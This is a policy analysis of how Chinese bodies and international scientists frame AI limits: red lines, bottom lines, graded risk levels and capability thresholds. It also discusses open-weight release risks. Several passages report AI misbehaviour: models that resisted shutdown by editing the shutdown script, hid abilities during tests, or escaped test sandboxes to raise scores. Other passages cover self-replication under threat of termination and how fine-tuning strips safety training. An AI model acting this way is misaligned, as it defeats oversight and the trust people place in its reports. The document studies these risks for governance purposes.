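The most detailed official Chinese texts on AI risk are the *AI Safety Governance Frameworks*, which TC260 has published every September since 2024. TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main regulator of the internet and AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the second version as the work of a broad coalition that included government-linked technical bodies, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

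TC260's first framework covers several of the dangers for which Western companies set capability thresholds. It warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. It recommends that developers keep sensitive weapons data out of training, remove features that people might abuse, and improve their ability to trace how customers use a system.

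One passage does contain a threshold in the technical sense. TC260 recommends registering AI systems whose computing power and reasoning ability reach "a certain threshold" (一定阈值), along with systems for particular industries, but it gives no figure for the threshold. A system that reached it would come to the authorities' attention, and its developer would have to protect it throughout its life, from design to maintenance. The passage does not call for halting development at the threshold.

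In the second version, from September 2025, TC260 turned to grading. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. (The upper four resemble the grades that Chinese law uses for disasters and other public emergencies.) Three factors determine the level:

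- the setting in which people use the AI
- how intelligent it is
- how widely people use it

A capability threshold in the style of OpenAI or Anthropic depends only on something like the second factor, and it applies to a model before anyone has decided how to use it. The Chinese scheme grades applications, so the same model could receive a low grade as a writing aid in a small office and a high grade in the control room of a power grid. This makes the scheme more like a risk threshold, though TC260's levels are verbal categories and not probabilities of harm.

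The scheme suits a regulator that deals with thousands of AI products, but it is less suited to a model that is dangerous wherever it runs. A developer's unreleased model has no users and perhaps no commercial setting, so two of the three factors would give it a low grade even if it could help a terrorist make a pathogen. Regulators could correct for this by grading a model on intelligence alone when its intelligence is very high.

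According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260's second framework also suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and a system that leaves the final decision to humans at critical stages. These provisions describe how people should be able to stop an AI, but don't specify which capability should make them do so.

Chinese experts used the term "bottom line" for the framework. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote in a commentary on the regulator's website, reported by China Daily, that the framework is meant to guard the bottom line of national security, social stability and long-term human survival. His institute's own framework for frontier AI uses red lines.

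### Framework 3.0

TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026. According to the official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 prepared the text under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The English half of the framework translates the title of its first appendix as "The grading principles for AI safety risks".

The opening principles of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) best show its vocabulary. In them, TC260 retains the three grading factors and calls for measures that match the resulting level. It also uses the phrase "safety bottom line" (安全底线) twice. It first calls for strict adherence to the bottom line and timely action against risks to the public, national security and human survival. It later calls for a firm bottom line so that AI always remains under human control. Neither hongxian ("red line") nor yuzhi ("threshold") appears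 in the principles.

In the second of these passages, TC260 repeats almost word for word Xi's April 2025 list of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The technical document thus took from his speech a set of administrative systems to build.

TC260's principles include a commitment to "actively research" shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks (积极研究应对人工智能灾难性风险的共识性准则). That research could lead to something stricter, such as a red line, but the wording implies that the norms don't exist yet.

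TC260's document itself shows the need for red lines. A box in the section on model risks cites industry reports of models that refused to shut down and altered the shutdown script to keep working, models that hid their abilities when they recognised a test, and models that broke out of isolated test environments into real external systems to improve their scores. Scientists who propose red lines would say that some of this behaviour crosses them. TC260 lists it under "behaviour that deviates from expectations" (行为偏离预期), one of several weaknesses of AI models.

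State media also presented the third framework mainly as a system of grades. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), published on China National Radio's website, points to its greater emphasis on classifying and grading risks and on matching measures to the level of risk. In the report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes three layers of assessment: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Western AI companies judge their own models, so third-party verification and regulators' spot checks would be a real addition if regulators made them compulsory for frontier models.

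An interview on state television shows how easily the term "red line" can be introduced and then dropped. In the transcript reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer says the new framework has specified prohibited acts in the downloading and use of open-source models and has "drawn red lines" (划出了红线), which would be limits on human use. The guest, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, describes a sliding scale rather than a prohibition. He says regulators should seek a "dynamic balance", with stricter measures where the risk turns out to be high and looser ones where it is low.

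China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) gives excerpts of the interview in English. They keep Wen's point about matching safety measures to risk, but where the interviewer had spoken of red lines, they mention only "strengthening the management" of open-source safety, so English readers would not know that the term had come up. Translators and journalists can also introduce the term by writing "red line" where an official text has "bottom line". Claims about what China has or hasn't called a red line should therefore be checked against the Chinese wording.

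### The industry's "risk baselines"

In December 2024, the AI Industry Alliance of China, a trade body with ties to the government, published a set of safety commitments, initially signed by seventeen Chinese companies. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) expanded them in July 2025, adding commitments on international cooperation and on risks from frontier AI. CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions that represents the country in international discussions of AI safety.

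The first commitment comes closest to a capability threshold. Signatories promise to set up a safety team, name someone responsible, and define "security and safety risk baselines" (安全风险基线). Jixian (基线, "baseline") is a fourth Chinese term for a limit. Engineers use it for a minimum standard, such as the security settings that every computer in a company must have. Neither the Chinese nor the English text of the commitments contains "red line" or "threshold".

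Each company sets its own baselines. In the English text, these should be "realistic", while in the Chinese they should fit actual needs (符合实际需求). The Chinese wording leaves a company even more room to decide what it needs. The commitments don't define any danger that every baseline must cover or require a company to delay a model that falls short. Companies promise to write down their procedures for dealing with risks, but this isn't an if-then commitment, because they don't have to name a point at which they would stop.

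Other commitments are more concrete. Companies promise to have specialist teams attack their models in tests (red teaming) before every release or update. For large models, the testing priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in fields such as education, health care, finance and law. A separate commitment covers the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and high-risk settings, without naming biological weapons or cyberattacks. CnAISDA says signatories will accept public oversight, and the state-backed institute that leads the project plans to follow up through disclosures and tests. If companies published their baselines as part of this, outsiders could compare them with Western capability thresholds.

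### "Capability thresholds set in advance"

The plainest use of the Western term "capability thresholds" in a text from a Chinese organisation came in November 2026, in a report on frontier AI from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The report recommends different responses to harms depending on how urgent they are and how bad they could become. It recommends quick containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, such as scams, and long-term monitoring for effects that build up slowly, such as those on jobs. Where damage could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that developers run dangerous capability evaluations before deployment, with "capability thresholds set in advance".

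The World Internet Conference report pairs these thresholds with four options that should stay available: human takeover, reduced functionality, a return to an earlier version, and shutdown. This is the structure of a safety framework, although the summary sets no threshold for any particular danger and does not specify which of the four responses should follow when a model reaches a threshold.

The wording may partly reflect who worked on the report. Zeng Yi, a Beijing-based researcher, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project. Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and SaferAI, which scored the Western companies' frameworks. Specialists in different countries probably share the term "capability threshold" by now, whatever words their governments prefer. The report states that it does not represent the position of any institution or country,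 so it is not evidence that the Chinese government has adopted the term.

Speeches and technical documents differ in vocabulary, but they don't divide neatly into red lines and thresholds. Li called for a red line and left it undefined. The technical documents mainly use grades and baselines, with an occasional threshold. "Bottom line" appears in both, as a political phrase that TC260 has adopted in its principles. The vocabulary probably differs because the texts serve different purposes. A premier at an international forum needs a phrase that signals resolve, while a standards committee has to give thousands of companies something they can apply to very different products. Chinese regulators can combine the two, as they did in the property rules by calling graded limits red lines, but their AI frameworks mostly use grades without that name.

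### Which of these texts bind anyone?

None of the AI texts above is law. Sheehan and Singer stress that the second framework "is not a binding regulatory document". Wen makes the same point about the third in China Daily, but adds that it "serves as a benchmark" that regulators may follow when overseeing companies. Chinese companies have good reason to take these frameworks seriously, because the regulator behind them also decides which AI services may reach the public. The industry commitments rely on self-regulation, and the World Internet Conference offers its report only as a reference.

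However, TC260's guidance can quickly become binding. Sheehan and Singer compare the second framework with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI guidance, and expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. TC260 published a plan for the necessary standards four months after the first framework, and rules on labelling AI-generated content were in force within about a year. Ten days after the second framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* describes a later draft whose categories extend to physical safety, influence on people's thinking and ethical harms. If regulators make such a standard compulsory, the grades will begin to work like the colour tiers for property developers.

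China already has numerical limits that an AI product must meet before launch, and they concern content. To offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must pass a safety assessment and register the service. TC260's 2024 security requirements for generative AI set the pass marks. Assessors put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. It must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. Unacceptable content includes incitement against the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Regulators don't call these figures red lines or capability thresholds, but the state set them, not the developer, and a model that misses them should not go on sale.

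## What did the scientists' red line statements ask for?

In Davos in January 2024, Premier Li Qiang called for an AI red line but did not define it. Two months later in Beijing, 24 scientists, executives and policy experts from China and abroad signed a statement that proposed five red lines.

### How the Beijing meeting came about

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Some of them later joined international discussions, including IDAIS, which four computer scientists started in October 2023. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio was from the Université de Montréal, and Stuart Russell was from the University of California, Berkeley. Yao and Bengio had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Zhang was a former president of Baidu.

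The scientists held their first meeting near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. They called for red lines but did not specify any. They also wanted developers to show regulators that their systems would not cross the lines. In the English version of the statement, developers "should demonstrate" this "to regulators' satisfaction". The Chinese version, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI published alongside the English, is stricter. It says developers must (必须) prove it to obtain the regulators' approval (以获得监管机构的批准), which amounts to a licence.

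The Beijing meeting took place on 10 and 11 March 2024. Its hosts were the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the American nonprofit FAR.AI, and the state-backed Beijing Academy of AI. On the second day the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), which is the organisers' own account, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but mentions no promise from any of them.

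IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 13 signatories from China, including Yao, Zhang, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the policy scholar Xue Lan, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Signatories from elsewhere include Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. Two of the Chinese signatories came from the developers Zhipu AI and ByteDance, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* points out that their signatures did not commit either company to any safety measure.

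### The five red lines

IDAIS called its list of red lines "non-exhaustive". Three of the lines forbid a capability, one forbids an action, and one forbids an effect on what people can do.

- Autonomous replication or improvement. The signatories ruled out any system that is "able to copy or improve itself" unless humans explicitly give their "approval and assistance". This forbids a capability. It covers exact copies and also new systems with similar or greater abilities.
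- Power seeking. No system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". This forbids an action, so a system may have the ability to gain power as long as it does not use it unduly.
- Assisting weapon development. No system should substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention. This forbids an effect, and the wording does not include "able to". It mentions only the design of weapons, while the companies' thresholds also cover obtaining materials and production.
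- Cyberattacks. No system should be "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses or comparable damage. This forbids a capability, but not that of a model that only helps a human hacker.
- Deception. No system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines. This forbids a capability. It protects the rest of the list, because tests for the other dangers mean little if a model can hide what it would do.

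The deception line also shows a drafting problem. It refers to a system's "capability to cross" the other lines, as though being able to cross a line were different from crossing it. That is true for power seeking, where the signatories forbid the action. For copying and cyberattacks, however, they forbid the ability, so any system capable of crossing the line has already crossed it. The organisers' summary adds to the confusion by describing a ban on systems that "can" seek power, which turns the one clear ban on an action into a ban on a capability.

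Read literally, the text rules out a model that is able to copy itself, even if it never has, but permits one that could take control of a company, as long as it hasn't tried. The signatories may not have intended a distinction between "able to" and "take actions", but a regulator enforcing the text would have to decide whether each red line covers a capability or an action.

The phrase "approval and assistance" is also ambiguous. If a developer tells an AI to build its own successor and then leaves it to work alone, people have approved the project but not assisted with it. If the line requires both, a system that can do this crosses it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research describes much the same ability, but reaching it only obliges the company to take further measures. If the line covers only self-improvement that nobody authorised, it has much less in common with Anthropic's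 threshold.

### Where the Beijing statement uses thresholds

The signatories asked governments to start registering AI models and training runs above "certain compute or capability thresholds" immediately, but gave no figures. A model above such a threshold might be harmless, but the government would know that it existed and could restrict its distribution if it proved dangerous. The 2023 statement had mentioned only a capability threshold. Adding compute makes it practical to register a training run in advance, because a developer can estimate how much compute the run will need before there is a model to test.

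After registration, each country's regulators would adopt requirements that matched a global standard, and an international audit would check whether they had. Countries that failed the audit would lose access to global markets. Developers themselves would have to show that their systems were safe, through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs".

The 2023 statement called for the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed a red line. The Beijing statement proposes measures to keep anyone from building or releasing such a system, but does not specify what should happen to one that already exists.

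### Changes from Venice to London

At their next meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the scientists linked the red lines to the kind of policy Anthropic had introduced. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes "early-warning thresholds", capability levels at which a model may cross or come close to a red line. The signatories wanted these thresholds to build on voluntary commitments "such as responsible scaling policies". One signatory, Sam Bowman, worked at Anthropic.

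A model below the early-warning thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, which the signatories define as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves whether to proceed.

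The Venice signatories also recommended automatic checks that would shut a model down if someone used it in conditions its safety case did not cover. Because such checks can stop a model from doing harm but cannot remove an ability it already has, they make most sense if the red lines apply to what a system does. Three months later, *Towards AI-45° Law* named early-warning thresholds "yellow lines".

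In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists explicitly defined the red lines in terms of AI behaviour. They called for "global verifiable red lines" for actions that AI must never take, and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Russell had argued for behavioural red lines in a World Economic Forum article four months earlier. The signatories included two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state-backed institute that runs the Chinese industry commitments.

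Concordia AI notes that earlier IDAIS statements had placed the risks largely in the future. The signatories in Shanghai wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". This may explain the shift to rules about behaviour, because a rule against using an ability can still do some good when it is too late to stop systems from having it.

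The fifth statement came from London in April 2026. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces it in both languages, and neither version contains "red line". The signatories asked governments and developers to jointly set "frontier cyber capability thresholds that trigger pre-deployment testing and delayed release". They wanted these in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". A delay could be temporary, giving defenders time to repair weaknesses, which matters most for open-weight models.

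For biology, the London signatories proposed grades of oversight similar to the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. For testing, authorities would get early access to models that might substantially help someone misuse biology, "so consequential judgements are not left to developers alone".

The scientists had thus moved from prohibiting a capability for cyberattacks to managing the release of models that have one. By their own account, frontier systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and some damage was now likely. A ban on the ability itself would have been hard to take seriously by then. They had not necessarily given up on red lines altogether, because the London meeting was about misuse by criminals and terrorists, and its statement mentions loss of control only as a future risk. The statement also shows that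 a threshold need not be a company's voluntary promise, since its thresholds would have legal force.

### What Chinese participants argue in their own names

Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI in Beijing, argued for red lines in a speech to ministers at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In the speech, which Concordia AI published, he says that nobody can tell how general-purpose AI will develop, that the stakes are high, and that progress may be exponential. He therefore wants governments to apply the precautionary principle, which means acting against a possible grave harm without waiting for proof. On that basis, he sees an urgent need to agree on red lines, which he describes as "risks that may be intolerable to the international community".

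Tse's red lines are closer to risk thresholds than to bans on particular abilities. He wants a network of testing bodies in every major centre of AI development to watch for early-warning indicators, and responses that begin when "certain risk thresholds are crossed". The responses could include more safety research, assurances and human oversight "until proven safe". A system that crossed a threshold could therefore return to normal use, as under an if-then commitment.

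The precautionary principle is a good reason to agree on limits early. It is less useful for deciding where to set them, because strict limits also have drawbacks, such as preventing some medical research. Tse leaves that decision to international negotiation.

Zeng's argument rests on distrust of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), he told the UN Security Council that people have not given superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues regard efforts to give AI good values as worthwhile but insufficient, because those values help only while the AI works as intended. They mean red lines to apply when it fails.

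Zeng signed the Beijing statement, but he and his co-authors call its list "somewhat ad hoc" because it has no theory behind it. In their own theory, something triggers a failure in an AI system, the system begins to harm people, and the harm spreads until it threatens human existence. A red line should keep out dangerous triggers, catch the failure quickly or slow the spread. They propose four:

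- AI must not be able to get round effective human oversight.
- It must not help anyone act against large numbers of people without their consent, for example by taking control of every self-driving car.
- It must not change the rules that govern infrastructure and the environment unless humans authorise it.
- It must not independently research technologies that do not benefit humanity.

This theory gives a clearer reason for each line, but the lines are no easier to check than the five Beijing lines. Zeng and his co-authors acknowledge that they still have to define a "critical decision" and a non-beneficial technology. They also place the Beijing line on weapons under independent research by AI, although a model that helps a terrorist develop a weapon isn't doing independent research. That case fits better under their line on actions against large numbers of people.

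Xue prefers the term "bottom lines". About a week after the Beijing meeting, he argued in an interview summarised by Concordia AI that countries have obvious common interests in preventing dangers such as loss of control. He said they could therefore agree on global bottom lines, much like the global rules for aviation safety, and leave the risks of ordinary uses to national governments. His argument depends more on shared interests than on uncertainty, so it would still hold if experts became much better at forecasting AI.

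Zhang Ya-Qin has called for investment in research to define red lines, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. He evidently doesn't consider the Beijing list final either.

Yao and Fu are important mainly as signatories. Yao signed all five IDAIS statements, and Fu signed those from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Yao also co-authored, with Zhang and Xue, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). The signatures show that Yao, a leading computer scientist, and Fu, a former senior diplomat, were willing to support red lines in public, but they don't show which of the arguments above persuaded them.

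### Is "red line" a Chinese term?

The history of the statements does not support the idea that red lines are a Chinese contribution and thresholds a Western one. Only four of the 19 people who signed the first call for red lines, in 2023, worked at Chinese institutions, and they signed it before Li's speech in Davos. The Beijing statement has "red lines" in its English title but not in its Chinese one, which, as Concordia AI points out, means "Beijing International Consensus on AI Safety" (北京AI安全国际共识).

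The Western participants did not treat the term "red lines" as a concession to their hosts. Silicon UK quotes the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who signed in Beijing, as reporting "remarkable agreement" about "the red lines humanity must never cross". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that Anthropic sorted capability thresholds into "red line" and "yellow line" capabilities. Western organisations also lead the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The IDAIS statements are joint texts, so they can't show who first suggested which words, but scientists on both sides clearly found both terms acceptable.

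### Are the red lines too vague to check?

Even people who like the idea of red lines worry that nobody could tell when a system had crossed one. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that the researchers interviewed were divided over red lines for AI that does its own research. One difficulty was that "self-improvement" could cover something as ordinary as an AI making software run faster. A precise definition creates another problem because, as one participant put it, "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it. Others feared that lines drawn too early would hold back useful work.

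In Beijing, the IDAIS signatories called for methods to "operationalize these red lines", or turn them into something testers can measure, before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing them. They also put the burden of proof on developers, so a regulator would not have to prove that a system was dangerous. In Venice, they added early-warning thresholds, which testers can check without waiting for a disaster. Testers might measure, for instance, how many of the steps needed for self-replication a model can complete.

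The early-warning thresholds are the best part of this answer. They let a red line stay broad while testers work with something narrower, and scientists can replace a test that proves unreliable without moving the line. Shifting the burden of proof to developers helps less, because a developer cannot prove that its system will never "unduly" increase its own power until someone has decided how much of an increase is undue.

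The timetable has also slipped. The signatories wanted measurable definitions before the danger arrived, but 16 months later, in Shanghai, they reported that some systems already undermined human control, and they were still asking for verifiable red lines.

In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Tsinghua researcher Dong Ting argues that scientists in different countries can work out together which capabilities to test and what evidence to require before release. Dong also argues that deciding where to draw the red lines will remain political even with verification, because no experiment will settle how much power an AI system should have.

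## How does the Shanghai AI Laboratory framework combine the two terms?

The scientists who met in Beijing and Venice wanted red lines that testers could check. To meet that need, the Shanghai AI Laboratory added a yellow line that a model reaches before the red line. Under its framework, developers do most of what an American company does at a capability threshold when a model reaches the yellow line.

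### The AI-45° Law

According to Concordia AI, Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, suggested yellow and red lines at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai. That December, he and three colleagues explained the idea in *Towards AI-45° Law*. They argue that developers mostly build a model first and add protections after someone finds a weakness, so safety falls further behind capability. They call this condition "crippled AI".

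The "law" is a rule for developers. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one, AI development should follow a straight line at 45 degrees, with both improving at the same rate. Zhou and his co-authors allow some deviation, but they place the red lines in the region far below that line, where a model has a lot of capability and little safety. They refer to the five red lines in the Beijing statement, and they expect the dangers in this region to grow as AI approaches human-level intelligence.

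Nobody can measure the angle, because capability and safety have no common unit. A line that rises at 45 degrees on one scale will rise at 20 degrees on another. Developers therefore can't use the law to work out how much safety a given model needs. The law does express a priority that suits Chinese officials, who like to speak of development and security as equals. At the 2025 World AI Conference, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under China's main economic planning agency, presented it as a leading example of Chinese thinking about frontier safety.

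The graph also changes what a red line is. The Beijing statement ruled out any system able to copy itself without human approval and assistance, however well it behaved. On the graph, two equally capable models can lie on different sides of the red line because one has better safeguards. Zhou and his co-authors don't remark on this change.

By contrast, the framework describes the yellow line in terms of capability alone, as a signal that "the capabilities of an AI system approach a dangerous level". A model that crosses it needs much stronger evidence of safety, as with the Venice statement's early-warning thresholds. The yellow line is meant to "complement and extend" policies such as Anthropic's, so its similarity to a capability threshold is deliberate.

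### The six stages of the framework

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published version 1.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets out a six-stage procedure. They offered it as a guideline to all developers of general-purpose models.

1. Risk identification. On AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the web page for this work, the laboratory's researchers sort risks by where they come from. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders, and loss of control from a model's own tendency to undermine control. Accidents come from human error or a model's misjudgment. Systemic risks arise when society's institutions don't fit the technology.
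2. Risk thresholds. The developer adopts red and yellow lines for the most serious dangers.
3. Risk analysis. The developer checks a model against the lines three times. Before development, it forecasts the model's abilities from scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's size and training and its performance. It then tests the finished model before release and monitors it afterwards.
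4. Risk evaluation. The results place the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. Risk mitigation. The developer applies the safeguards that the zone requires, and repeats the evaluation until the risk is acceptable.
6. Risk governance. Committees and review boards inside the company make sure that all this happens.

Stages like these are common in risk management, and Concordia AI itself notes that the framework resembles frontier safety frameworks elsewhere. The way the second stage leads to the fourth is unusual.

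### From an unacceptable outcome to a test

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the laboratory's technical report on applying version 1.0, red lines are "unacceptable outcomes" and yellow lines are concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to them. The developer starts with the outcome and works backwards. It looks for combinations of three things that could bring the outcome about:

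- The deployment environment, which includes where and how people use the model, what rules apply there, and who is watching.
- The threat source, which might be a terrorist, a careless operator or the model itself.
- The enabling capability, meaning what the model could do if nobody had added safeguards.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* includes a red line for biology, defined as the outcome of making harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. The following invented scenario could lead to that outcome. A person with a little laboratory experience wants to grow a pathogen and has found a published method, but every attempt fails. An online chatbot that can be used anonymously works out from the person's description what went wrong each time. The environment is a public service without identity checks, the threat source is the person, and the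 enabling capability is diagnosing failed experiments.

The capability is the easiest of the three to test. Tse and colleagues advise paying particular attention to "bottleneck" capabilities, those that most directly determine whether the harm can happen. In the invented case, the bottleneck is help with troubleshooting, since the person already has the written method.

The laboratory used two kinds of biological test. In one, the model has to find and correct errors in laboratory protocols. The other measures a model's knowledge of hazardous biology and ability to reason about it, and how often the model refuses to share this information when it should. The framework's suggested benchmarks include WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which tests practical research skills such as reading protocols and working with DNA sequences.

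The last step, turning the scores into a zone, is the weakest. In July 2025 the laboratory said it could not rule out the yellow zone for most of the models it tested, and that a firmer answer would need more detailed threat modelling. A benchmark can show that a model knows how to rescue a failed experiment, but not whether the person in the scenario would succeed with the model's help, which is what the red line is about. American companies have the same difficulty, but they can at least try to resolve it with uplift studies.

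Unlike the Beijing line on weapons, this red line also has no qualifier such as "substantially". Taken literally, it would cover anything that makes a dangerous agent slightly easier to obtain, including a textbook. The developer therefore has to judge how much help is too much when it assigns the zone.

### Green, yellow and red zones

The two lines create three zones. The table lists the decision for each zone under the laboratory's technical report and under the framework for open-weight models that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026.

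| Zone | Models in general (2025) | Open-weight models (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release of the weights, with documentation and monitoring of the effects |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Restricted or staged release |
| Red | Suspension of development, deployment or both until the developer has adequately reduced the risks | Suspension or postponement of release until a new evaluation |

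The colours recall the tiers for Chinese property developers, but the scheme has another source in British safety regulation. Tse and colleagues label the zones "broadly acceptable", "tolerable" and "unacceptable", the terms British regulators use for industrial hazards. In Britain, a risk in the middle zone must be "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle known as ALARP. Koessler and colleagues list ALARP among the ways to divide risk into more than two tiers.

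As a guide, British regulators treat a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The zones for open-weight models have no such figures. Tse and colleagues recommend "holistic judgment" instead, which is realistic given how little anyone can measure. But two honest developers could then put the same model in different zones.

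The zones also show that a red line in this framework works as a risk threshold. A developer assigns a zone to a model that may not have hurt anyone, so it must be possible to place a model in the red zone because it would probably lead to an outcome such as a biological attack, before that outcome occurs. The laboratory calls its red lines "intolerable thresholds".

The red zone's suspension lasts only until the developer has adequately reduced the risks. The Shanghai red line therefore would not meet Schuett and colleagues' definition of a red line, which makes no allowance for safeguards. The Shanghai red line's effects are close to those of OpenAI's Critical threshold.

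### From version 1.0 to version 2.0

The laboratory revised its tests between the two main versions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reached version 1.5 in February 2026, partly because of the spread of AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The laboratory added tests of whether agents pick up unsafe shortcuts as they build up their own memory and tools, and of whether a model copies itself elsewhere when repeatedly threatened with termination. It also began to test remedies, such as a training method that makes models harder to manipulate. The update covered five areas but not biology, so the uncertain July 2025 finding on biology did not change.

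Version 2.0 of the framework itself followed in July 2026. Tse and colleagues describe it in the course of adapting it to open-weight models, without listing what is new, and their account shows more continuity than change. The six stages are still there, along with both lines and the three zones. The red lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. (Manipulation is not one of the Beijing scientists' five lines.)

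The framework is most specific about the yellow zone. Under version 2.0, the developer of a yellow-zone model checks who its customers are, filters the model's inputs and outputs, and oversees where and how people deploy it. All three measures assume that the model runs on computers the developer controls. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so their developers can no longer use a large part of the framework's safeguards once they release the models.

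### Why an open-weight model crosses a threshold earlier

Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, wrote the framework for open-weight models. It applies only to those at or near the frontier, and it begins with the benefits of openness, such as independent scrutiny and local control of data.

The framework uses three terms for a limit. Red lines are the unacceptable outcomes from version 2.0. Risk thresholds, which give the relevant chapter its title, are "clear boundaries for unacceptable risks". Capability thresholds are levels of ability in the model, and Tse and colleagues argue that these may need to be lower when the weights are open. The framework derives the limit on capability from a limit on risk, much as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

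An invented example illustrates the argument for lower capability thresholds. Suppose testers score how much a model helps an attacker from 0 to 100, and society can tolerate no more than 60. A closed model would score 80 without safeguards, but its refusals and account checks keep the score at or below 50, which is within the limit. If the developer publishes the weights, an attacker can remove the refusals and train the model further on biological data, which raises the score to 85. If extra training added the same five points to other models, the developer could publish only a model that scores 55 or less without safeguards.

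The tolerable amount of help is 60 in both cases, and only the permissible capability changes. Tse and colleagues blur this distinction once, when they write that proprietary models "can tolerate higher risk thresholds". By their own definition, that would mean the public should accept more danger from a closed model than from an open one. They presumably mean capability thresholds, the term they use when making the same point about attackers.

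Much of the argument depends on who those attackers are. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of an AI company. The developer of a closed model can try to keep some of them out. Publishing the weights gives them all access at once, and they can build on each other's work, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and post the altered model for anyone to download. The largest models need expensive hardware, which limits who can run them, and Tse and colleagues accept that at the frontier the danger is concentrated among well-resourced actors. That limit is weaker if somebody hosts the altered model as a service.

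The safeguards that remain in published weights don't last. According to the research Tse and colleagues collect, a few harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training, and an attacker can get the model to write those examples itself. Some techniques for making a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. The developer should therefore attack its own model before release and judge the model by the worst version those attacks produce. The most durable protection they know of is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, because nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned. Users can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

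The Shanghai AI Laboratory framework is more lenient toward closed models than current practice in the West. It would let a developer assess a closed model as it will be deployed, with refusals and monitoring in place. OpenAI first tests a version that almost never refuses. This is safer, because a developer that sees only the protected version will not know how much the model's safety depends on those protections.

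### Added risk and society's resilience

The limits in the framework for open-weight models also change with marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what already exists. Releasing an open model adds little danger if it only offers what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. Tse and colleagues would therefore require the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed models, standard testing for those that equal them, and lighter measures for those well below.

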